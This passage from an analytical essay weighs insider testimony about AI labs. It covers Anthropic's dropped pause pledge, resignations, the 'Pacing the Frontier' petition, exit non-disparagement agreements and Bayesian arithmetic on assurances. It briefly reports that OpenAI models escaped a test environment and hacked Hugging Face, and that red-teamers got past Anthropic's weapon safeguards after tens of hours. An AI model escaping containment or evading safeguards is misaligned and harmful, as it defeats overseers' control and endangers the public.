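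One of these exchanges was in writing. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and said the critic evidently hadn't read the document. Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked that he agreed with the reply.

After version 3 came out, Hubinger said that people had misunderstood him: he had shown that the text was clear, contrary to the critic's claim, and whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. He added that he had always said RSPs would work mainly by leading to regulation, and that people should expect less from them now that regulation looked very unlikely.

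Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a website's owner tells a worried user that the privacy policy plainly commits the site to never sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them all. The owner could say he had only described the policy, but the user had obviously wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Habryka noted that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on the subject, and its terms made no exception for a change of policy.

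Habryka's argument is stronger. The critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", and few readers would take "we commit to pause" to mean "we commit to pause unless we rewrite this". An outsider who relied on Hubinger's reply in 2023 to predict the company's behaviour would have been wrong, even though Hubinger was accurate about the text and his reading of his own words is possible.

Karnofsky was less sure how widespread the problem was. When a commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge, he said this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Mostly he had seen people quote Hubinger. Habryka's dozen conversations are evidence against Karnofsky's doubts, but they are one man's memory of private talk, and most of the employees are unnamed. People ran into the same difficulty over the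 Claude 3 launch.

### How insiders explained the change

Insiders gave different reasons. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to bind the company unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), the company said in its announcement that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete. Hubinger pointed to the lack of regulation.

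Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, played down that last reason as old news. He said the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He and METR had developed the idea of such policies in 2023 to speed up companies' work on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a company whose competitors rushed ahead, but a company using it was supposed to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

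Karnofsky's main example of a flaw was the next safety level, ASL-4. People generally understood it to require that even state-backed hackers couldn't steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well build models that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet it in that time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly help its less careful competitors.

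Karnofsky also said that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the line could have been extremely damaging, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports the same justification and notes that the incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Friends at Anthropic who reassured people in 2025 that its models were safely below the threshold may have been right, but they relied on assessments made under pressure to reach that answer.

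Karnofsky observed that people gave different accounts of what had changed because they had understood the policy's goals differently from the start. If so, the employees who vouched for the RSP were vouching for somewhat different things. Some saw it as a binding promise to stop, while Karnofsky saw it as a first draft. An outsider who heard ten of them praise it could have wrongly concluded that they agreed on what it was.

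In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had tried to trace the frontier promise, discussed the merits of the new policy separately from trust, and pointed out that Karnofsky hadn't worked at Anthropic when the company made the commitments. A defender of the change wrote elsewhere that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. That is true, and the policy always said that Anthropic could revise it, but the distinction is less comforting to someone who joined the company because of the part it removed.

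### Who saw it coming

Habryka, who has an amateur's background in computer security, says he told people for years that Anthropic would loosen its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, because no company moving at that speed could keep out a determined state. He says employees told him that he lacked the expertise and should defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security. Karnofsky's post supports Habryka's argument. Karnofsky had also thought such security unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he considered the goal worth stating and expected to "figure something out" later.

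The main evidence for Habryka's forecast is his own recollection, but other people's comments give it some support. In an early discussion of the RSP, another reader agreed with him that its conditions seemed unlikely to make Anthropic stop scaling. In 2026, another participant in the thread wrote that Habryka's view of RSPs had held up better than their own, though they disagreed with much of what he now concluded.

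Eliezer Yudkowsky also claimed credit, saying that people should notice how often he turned out to be right to call such things empty. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit, and asked where he had called the RSP empty in advance. The request is fair, because someone who doubts every promise will be right about each one that fails. Judging a forecaster's record also requires knowing which promises he expected to fail and which of those held.

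People hostile to Anthropic could also be wrong. Three months before version 3 of the RSP, Mikhail Samin reported that people familiar with the leaders' thinking had told him the policy's commitments were irrelevant to the leaders' decisions. Karnofsky, by contrast, says they weighed on the company's assessments every day and that he needed a year to get them changed. That effort would have been unnecessary if everyone had ignored the commitments.

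Supporters of the policy also got some things right. In October 2023 Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures, and by making a pause more likely if those measures came too slowly. He seems to have been right about the urgency. Karnofsky credits the RSP with making it much harder to jailbreak Anthropic's models, that is, to trick them into giving forbidden help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and he doubts they would have done so without the RSP.

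How much harder is in dispute. Habryka estimated that jailbreaking any model takes roughly ten hours, and thought this would barely delay a serious attacker. Others replied that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. Someone who had tested the biological safeguards said their team found a way past them after something like 40 hours of work, which Anthropic fixed once the team reported it. Christiano's prediction about urgency therefore looks sound, even if the result was modest, but his prediction about a pause can no longer come true in the form he had in mind.

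### Karnofsky's warning as a forecast

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025 and released that October, Karnofsky warned against treating a safety policy as ironclad. Anthropic dropped the pledge seven months after the recording, so on a plain reading he was right.

He was also the person making the change happen, and had begun to push for it in February 2025, five months before the interview. So the remark is poor evidence that he can predict what companies will do, and it shouldn't add weight to his predictions about things he doesn't influence, such as whether Anthropic's leaders will behave well under pressure.

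For a listener in 2025, though, Karnofsky's comment was one of the most useful things any insider had said about the policy. A senior employee had little reason to talk down a document that made his employer look trustworthy unless he meant it. The comment was also more valuable coming from him than from an outside critic, because he could affect the outcome. Anyone who had heard both Karnofsky and the employees who talked about masts would have done better to believe Karnofsky, because he worked on the policy itself.

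Habryka found dealing with Anthropic on this subject "pretty universally terrible", but he made an exception for Karnofsky and called his comments consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed and quoted an older piece by Karnofsky that described commitments to delay AI development if safeguards weren't ready. The same piece contained an escape clause in case others didn't go along, but the employees Habryka spoke to hadn't described the commitment as having one.

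### Scoring the claims

The table below compares the main claims with what happened. Readers can't use it to estimate how often warnings or assurances are right in general, because these cases are famous for something going wrong or people falling out. Reporters don't investigate a start-up whose managers quit in anger and whose founder proved to be honest, and few people write long posts about a promise that a lab kept.

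Studying only known frauds can make insider walkouts look like much stronger evidence than they are. In an invented example, five of 1,000 young companies are frauds, and managers resign in protest over the founder's dishonesty at four of the frauds and 46 of the other companies. Someone who studied only the frauds would find an earlier walkout at 80% of them and might conclude that walkouts predict fraud very well, but only four of the 50 companies with walkouts, or 8%, are frauds. That is still sixteen times the rate among all 1,000 companies, so a walkout would be an excellent reason to ask for an audit, but not enough to be sure of the result. The cases here don't show how often insiders are right, whether they vouch for a leader or warn against one.

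| Claim | Speaker | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would work for humanity's benefit without needing a financial return | OpenAI's founders | December 2015 | Partly kept. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured it in 2025 |
| Bankman-Fried lies, misreports numbers and runs the firm negligently | Alameda's management team | April 2018 | Borne out, though nobody predicted the fraud |
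| Vouches for Bankman-Fried "very much so" | William MacAskill | 2022 | FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him in 2023 |
| Anthropic's RSP makes clear when it commits to pause | Evan Hubinger | 2023 | True of the text. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026 |
| Policies like the RSP create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely | Paul Christiano | October 2023 | Urgency partly borne out, on Karnofsky's account. The pause pledge is gone |
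| Altman was not consistently candid with the board | Four OpenAI directors | November 2023 | Partly supported by later testimony. A law firm found that his conduct didn't require removal |
| The board should resign and Altman should return | More than 700 OpenAI employees | November 2023 | He returned. The letter says little about whether he had been candid |
| Safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI | Jan Leike | May 2024 | Supported by reports that his team never got its promised computing power |
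| OpenAI won't behave responsibly near human-level AI | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Too early to score |
| Anthropic will loosen its ASL-4 security requirements before it has to meet them | Oliver Habryka | Before 2026, by his own account | Borne out in February 2026 |
| People who treat safety policies as ironclad will be disappointed | Holden Karnofsky | July 2025 | Borne out in February 2026, by a change he led |

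## Who joins, who stays and who speaks

The managers who had called Sam Bankman-Fried dishonest left his trading firm in 2018. Anyone who asked his staff about him in the summer of 2022 would mostly have met people who had stayed or joined since, and could have heard only praise without anyone lying.

Outsiders who ask friends at an AI lab about it face a selection effect, because the people they hear from aren't a representative sample. Sceptics turn down jobs or never apply, and the company picks among the rest. Some employees who become disappointed leave, and only some of those who stay talk to outsiders.

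### The people who never join

When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he described why others stay away. Some think that frontier AI companies make the world worse by speeding up the race, and that nobody should work at one. Others want to restrain AI development and think they can do it better from outside, since the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent, encouraging groupthink and making people less willing to speak out against the company, but he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on that point.

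People who found one of these arguments decisive don't work at Anthropic, so an outsider who calls a friend there won't reach them. Carlsmith himself felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. Anthropic's employees probably share that judgement more often than equally well-informed people elsewhere, and many will have held it before they joined. When an employee tells a friend that the company does more good than harm, she may partly be repeating the opinion that led her to apply.

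Some people join a lab despite having doubts about it. Carlsmith knows several safety-minded people who work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there. An outsider can therefore learn something by asking a friend what she thought of the lab before she joined. If she had doubts and lost them, something at the lab changed her mind, and the outsider can ask what it was. Her admiration is much weaker evidence if she already had it when she joined.

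Outsiders almost never learn whom a lab rejected, or why. Interviewers can produce a loyal staff without screening for loyalty, just by preferring candidates who seem likely to enjoy the job. Fear of AI doesn't seem to disqualify anyone, because Anthropic hired Carlsmith after he had spent years publishing on how AI systems might seize power. He reported being substantially more worried about misalignment (AI acting on goals its makers didn't intend) than the typical leader or staff member there. A lab's staff can therefore include many people who fear AI but few who distrust the lab.

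### What a resignation reveals

Mrinank Sharma was in a good position to know whether Anthropic was cutting corners. He led its Safeguards Research Team, whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish's unsigned commentary *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* quotes him as warning in his letter that "the world is in peril" and that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

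The commentary took this to mean that Anthropic compromises its values under commercial pressure, but the letter is vaguer than that. Sharma also criticized himself and society at large, and even Intelligibberish acknowledged that he named no incidents. The head of safeguards at a careless lab might have written such a letter, but so might a conscientious person leaving a careful lab to study poetry, as Sharma said he would. The wording therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. His departure may deserve slightly more weight, if people in his job leave careless labs somewhat faster than careful ones.

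The quoted passages don't mention Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company dropped later the same month. He may have known about the change, since work on it had been going on for a year, but the dates alone are weak evidence that he left in protest.

His plan to study poetry gives him much less reason than a researcher moving to a competitor to describe his departure as a matter of principle. Intelligibberish cites a New York Times essay by Jacob Silverman, who observed that most departing safety researchers go to competing labs and called their resignation letters "de facto cover letters".

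Zoe Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in the same week was far more informative. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, and she announced her departure in the New York Times the next day. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had said, though she didn't think advertising was immoral. Outsiders can watch what the company does with its advertisements and decide whether she was right.

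The two resignations don't show how many colleagues felt the same way but stayed, and neither do the 2024 departures of safety staff from OpenAI.

### What it cost to sign "Pacing the Frontier"

People who stay can also speak publicly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement released on 28 July, employees of AI companies warned that capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed by the day of its release. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

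Employees who publicly warn about what their employer is building usually risk something, and outsiders give them credit for it. The employees who signed this petition risked little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with him. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Anthropic publicly supported the petition the same day, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI responded that the world may one day need to pace AI's advance, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

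Some of the first signatories may have shown more courage than this suggests, because the petition circulated among staff before publication, when they may not have known their companies would back it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. A signature from a Google engineer may therefore be slightly stronger evidence about the person than one from an Anthropic engineer.

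The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the drafters for asking only for preparation, which let people sign without believing a slowdown was needed yet. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording played down the danger. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz answered that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

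That may be good politics, but it makes a signature hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes signatories with serious reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather see it planned than improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they didn't want a pause.

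akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list of signatories on the day of the launch. Evan Hubinger is on it, and so is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September as a critic of its safety work. Since Amodei and Coxon both signed, a signature can't help an outsider decide which of them is right about Anthropic.

The share of staff who signed is a rough measure of opinion. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of employees it had on LinkedIn:

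| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI than OpenAI's staff do, or they may have found it easier to sign a petition that their chief executive had signed. The figures fit either explanation. They also come from the first day, when some employees had probably not yet heard of the petition, so a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition.

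The list contains better evidence than the totals. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though senior people at their companies supported the petition. Some may dislike publicity, but others may have thought that signing by name could hurt them.

Another 70 added comments, a few of them blunt. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to keep them under control, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". An outsider can learn much more from these comments than from a signature, because the employees chose the words and many of their colleagues wouldn't have written them. But only about 6% of the signatories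 commented, and they may not be typical of the rest.

Other staff letters have put employees at odds with their employers. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A signature on either letter gives an outsider better evidence of what staff think of their employer than a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" does.

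The July petition is better evidence of how staff see the danger from AI in general. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement was striking among companies with so many bitter rivalries.

### The critics outside

An outsider who hears too little criticism from inside a lab may turn to critics elsewhere, but those critics aren't a representative sample either. During the argument over Claude 3, a commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* wrote that people who criticise organisations are "often selected for both more conflict than is optimal, and more paranoia" than the facts justify.

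The commenter thought this harmed everyone. A shady organisation can dismiss even serious criticism by pointing out, correctly, that the critic is combative and suspicious. An honest organisation will almost certainly respond the same way, so outsiders learn little from the response. With so little to correct them, critics can drift into believing in conspiracies that don't exist.

The commenter's charge is plausible, though it came without figures and is convenient to make against anybody who complains. If Carlsmith is right that Anthropic's pull on the community discourages people from speaking against it, most of the criticism will come from the people who least mind a quarrel, while calmer people with the same doubts keep them private. Even-tempered critics are a biased sample too, because someone who compares two versions of a safety policy and finds nothing alarming rarely writes a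 post about it.

Criticism from someone who usually defends a lab can be stronger evidence than criticism from a habitual critic. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the habitual critic would condemn a bad lab 95% of the time and a good one 80% of the time. His criticism should lower a 50% belief that the lab is good only to about 46%. If the defender would condemn a bad lab 30% of the time and a good one 5% of the time, her criticism should lower the same belief to about 14%. A critic's temperament matters much less when he quotes a document that anyone can read.

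### When more friends add nothing

In the first worked example, a friend's word had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raised an outsider's belief from 50% to 60%. If five such friends reached their views independently, the outsider can multiply their ratios to get about 7.6, which raises the belief from 50% to about 88%.

If all five are repeating what one executive told them, and her assurance has a ratio of 1.5, the belief should stop at 60%, however many friends pass it on.

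In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one who has more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The extra believers don't make the claim more credible in either case.

Goldman proved this with the likelihood ratio. Call the claim H, and suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe it. Their combined ratio is the product of two parts:

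- the probability that X believes H if it is true, divided by the probability that X believes it if it is false;
- the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false.

A blind follower always agrees with X, so the ratio for Y is 1 divided by 1, and Y adds no evidence. Y also adds none by agreeing with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

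He described two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections X hadn't considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. At a lab, an engineer who has seen the security budget herself is like the second eyewitness. A colleague who heard the executive's assurance and then asked to see the plans for a pause is closer to the second case.

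Even a little checking by the other four friends helps. If each would repeat the assurance 88% of the time at a good lab and 80% of the time at a bad one, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. All five assurances together would then raise the belief that the lab is good to about 69%.

John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. That is a good reason for caution about a community whose members share houses, employers and a web forum. Goldman also thought that a small group could outweigh a larger one if its members were more reliable and more independent. With the numbers used here, three friends who had each investigated separately would raise the belief to 77%, while thirty whose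 only evidence came from the same staff meeting would leave it at 60%.

The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound for anyone who is as likely to repeat a false assurance as a true one, but few people may be that undiscriminating. If five friends each decided to believe this executive and not her colleagues, their choices may be some evidence that she is reliable, so the right figure for the five friends could be slightly above 60%.

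Departures weaken the evidence in a different way. In the table's example, 900 of 1,000 employees at a good lab would vouch for it, as would 600 of 1,000 at a bad lab. The table shows how much evidence one assurance provides as the employees who would not vouch leave or stop speaking.

| Whom an outsider can ask | Would vouch, good lab | Would vouch, bad lab | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
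|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Half of those who wouldn't vouch have left | 900 of 950 | 600 of 800 | 1.26 | 56% |
| Half of those who wouldn't vouch have left, and half of the rest avoid outsiders | 900 of 925 | 600 of 700 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Everyone who wouldn't vouch has left | 900 of 900 | 600 of 600 | 1 | 50% |

Once the ratio reaches 1, asking fifty employees is no better than asking one. The useful evidence is now the number of people who have left, which is 100 at the good lab and 400 at the bad one. Staff turnover figures would therefore help an outsider, particularly if they separated people who left because they distrusted the company from those who left for better pay or to move house.

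How the outsider found the friend also matters. If he has stayed in touch with an old housemate since before she applied, he would hear her opinion whether she stayed or left, so her assurance keeps its ratio of 1.5. If he asks whoever at a party happens to work at the lab, he will hear only from people who haven't left.

### Finding the people who are missing

An outsider who hears the same assurance from several friends can find out how many sources it has by asking each friend how she knows, who told her, when, and whether she checked. If four of five friends name the same staff meeting, he has only two sources. Insiders can often trace a claim further, which is why one participant in the Claude 3 argument publicly asked Hubinger to find out what Anthropic's leaders had promised to whom.

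These questions also help answer John Hardwig, who described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman replied that someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. An outsider who can't inspect a lab's security can still learn whether his friend has inspected it.

Listing names before asking anyone helps an outsider find the people who have left. Suppose he knows five people who joined a lab in the same year. Three still work there and vouch for it, and two have left and won't vouch for it. If he asks only the three who stayed, his belief that the lab is good rises from 50% to 77%. If he asks all five, and they judged separately, it falls to about 17%, because a refusal to vouch is four times as likely at the bad lab as at the good one (0.4 against 0.1).

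People who turned down an offer know less about daily life at the lab, but they remember what it told recruits. Mikhail Samin says Anthropic's leaders gave prospective employees the assurance about the frontier, so several people who declined jobs in 2022 could compare what they heard and how it was worded.

An anonymous survey could reach employees who would never talk to an outsider, but only if most of them answered. If 30% of the staff respond and nine in ten of those trust the leadership, the share of all staff who trust it could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. The survey would also miss former employees unless the organisers wrote to them too.

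Among former employees, those who left for ordinary reasons may be the most useful sources. Someone who moved because her husband found work in another city doesn't have to defend a decision to resign in protest or to stay.

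## What insiders may not say, and what their silence shows

A former employee who left a lab on good terms may still have signed an agreement that stops her from talking about the lab. Current employees are also restricted in what they can say. An outsider who hears nothing bad from either has to work out whether they had no criticisms or weren't free to share them.

### Secrets and other confidential matters

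Labs keep much more confidential than how to train a frontier model. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, distinguished trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, his commentary on an open letter he had signed. He defined trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Confidential information, by his definition, is anything that isn't public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage.

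Most of what outsiders want to know about a lab's conduct is confidential but would be little use to a competitor. An employee could lose her job for telling an old housemate about a meeting in which a manager decided to skip a safety test, even though that decision, unlike a training recipe, is not a trade secret.

*Asks for Anthropic*, a critic's list of requests to the company, included one that it encourage its staff to discuss their views with outsiders. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he already felt welcome to, and often did so with friends and at public events, but that being accurate without revealing anything confidential took far more effort than people might think. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they couldn't use anything they had learned from LessWrong and needed an independent public source for every claim. He guessed that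 most of his colleagues rarely wrote in public because it was exhausting and readers would treat any slip as a lie.

One reader thought discussing Anthropic online was stressful for employees mainly because the company's plan makes little sense and is hard to defend. That may be true of some employees. But if Hatfield-Dodds is right about the effort these discussions take, many would stay quiet at a well-run lab too, so a friend's reluctance to discuss her employer online is weak evidence about the lab.

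Several times when another critic faulted Anthropic, someone told them that it "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes". The critic accepted that this might be true but had no way to check. Like Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best, the reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that people would be about as likely to offer it if it were false. An employee would help more by naming the kind of thing she has in mind, such as a test result or a letter to a regulator, so that outsiders could look out for it later.

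### What people signed when they left OpenAI

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders speculated about the reasons and former staff said almost nothing. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper then saw the company's exit agreement. According to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

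Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Piper's second report made his account harder to accept. In two cases she reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One man refused to sign and sought legal advice, then heard that OpenAI could stop him from selling his shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put departing employees' equity at risk. Chief executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision.

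On 23 May OpenAI told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some may still be barred from criticising the company.

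That exception may affect what Anthropic's founders can say about OpenAI. Mikhail Samin quotes a report that they seem to have signed a mutual agreement when they left, though nobody has published the details. If it still applies, their restraint about OpenAI isn't a sign of approval. One participant in the online discussion thought an active obligation of this kind should disqualify former lab staff from most policy and evaluation jobs, and so was surprised that those in such jobs hadn't said whether they had one.

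Quartz reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI openly. The later memo implies that he didn't lose it, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. Most of the others gave in, according to Piper. Before her report, an outsider who knew several former employees might have been somewhat reassured that none of them complained, but the agreement was enough to explain their silence.

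### Anthropic's severance terms

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and to promise never to mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and later joined Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed one.

Nanda published the clauses of his agreement with Anthropic in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential. He could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British employment law. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him, which he appreciated. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely.

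Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said publicly that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

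Habryka said the word "unclear" looked to him like a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit, but said he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known. A further reply on Anthropic's behalf said the company wasn't claiming that it had never offered a confidential agreement. Habryka asked the company to confirm outright that it had.

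The published clause shows that McCandlish's description was wrong about at least Nanda's agreement. It is much harder to tell whether he knew that. Someone who speaks for a company often relies on what its lawyers or personnel staff have told him, and Nanda himself suggested that the error was innocent, though he had more reason than most to be annoyed.

A start-up founder defended Anthropic's terms. The severance templates the founder had received from a leading investor and a leading law firm contained both clauses. A person who refuses such a deal usually gives up only a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas people at OpenAI thought they might lose millions of dollars. Samin reports that at least one Anthropic employee, whom he doesn't name, objected to the clause and that the company refused to change it. Others complained that Anthropic should have spoken up when the OpenAI story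 broke. Anthropic says it began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo, but it didn't tell the public until Habryka had raised the matter.

After Anthropic released him from the agreement, Nanda had little to reveal. He was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety jobs to several friends. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to push the frontier and had clearly changed its policies since the first Claude without a clear public explanation. People had argued about nearly the same thing in March 2024, after the launch of Claude 3, when Nanda was still under a promise not to criticise Anthropic. He would have been an unusually good witness, because he thought well of the company and had worked there in 2022, when the assurance about the frontier was supposedly circulating.

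Outsiders can now ask former Anthropic employees whether they signed such an agreement, since McCandlish said they may answer. They can then ask those who did whether the company has released them completely, as it did Nanda, or only to raise safety concerns. *Asks for Anthropic*, written after McCandlish's statement, still requested that the company fully release everyone.

### Approval rules and informal pressure

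Joe Carlsmith agreed his terms with Anthropic before he joined, and he published them. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, which concerns Claude's character. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he planned to keep Anthropic's communications staff informally updated. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information, lack of time, and scrutiny of the opinions of anyone at an AI company. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

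Because the terms are public, outsiders can interpret his silence differently depending on the subject. If he never criticises the document that describes Claude's character, they can't tell whether he has no criticism or the company didn't approve it. If he never criticises Anthropic's lobbying, the approval rule isn't the reason, although the social pressure he mentioned might be. Most outsiders never ask a friend at a lab what her own rules are, though she could describe them in a minute.

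Rules about talking to the media are usually stricter. In an online exchange with a critic of the labs, a Google DeepMind researcher described how they believed a large, cautious company handles interviews, without quoting any written policy. Staff get permission to appear on podcasts or speak to journalists partly because the company trusts them not to say anything that would produce a damaging headline. Its communications department often insists on the right to edit the podcast. Someone who causes trouble stops getting permission, and might be fired for continuing without it. Posting something provocative on social media is much less serious.

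The researcher could still say a fair amount about the dangers being real, but advised people to assume that anyone who speaks to a large audience, especially for a large company, isn't fully speaking their mind. The researcher was rather sad that viewers of their recent interview might draw the wrong conclusions.

The critic thought this misled the public, because listeners to such podcasts hear plenty of optimism about alignment and none of the horror that the critic considers appropriate. The critic wanted researchers who favour stopping to say so in a friendly aside, and thought that a lab that responded by barring them from discussing their research in public would be a bad place to work. Evan Hubinger can apparently say such things and keep his job at Anthropic. The DeepMind researcher replied that the job of the people who handle media requests is to limit bad publicity, so their decisions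 reveal little about how engineers or senior executives would act in a crisis.

The researcher is probably right, but the exchange also gives outsiders a reason to value private conversation. Someone who picks their words carefully on a podcast may be much franker over dinner. If a friend sounds cheerful about her lab in an interview, that should barely change an outsider's view of it, but the same cheerfulness at home deserves more weight.

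### What hearing nothing is worth

Silence can still be evidence, depending on how likely bad news was to get out. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is behaving well. If it were misbehaving, he would hear about it half the time, and he never hears bad reports about a lab that behaves well. (The numbers are invented.)

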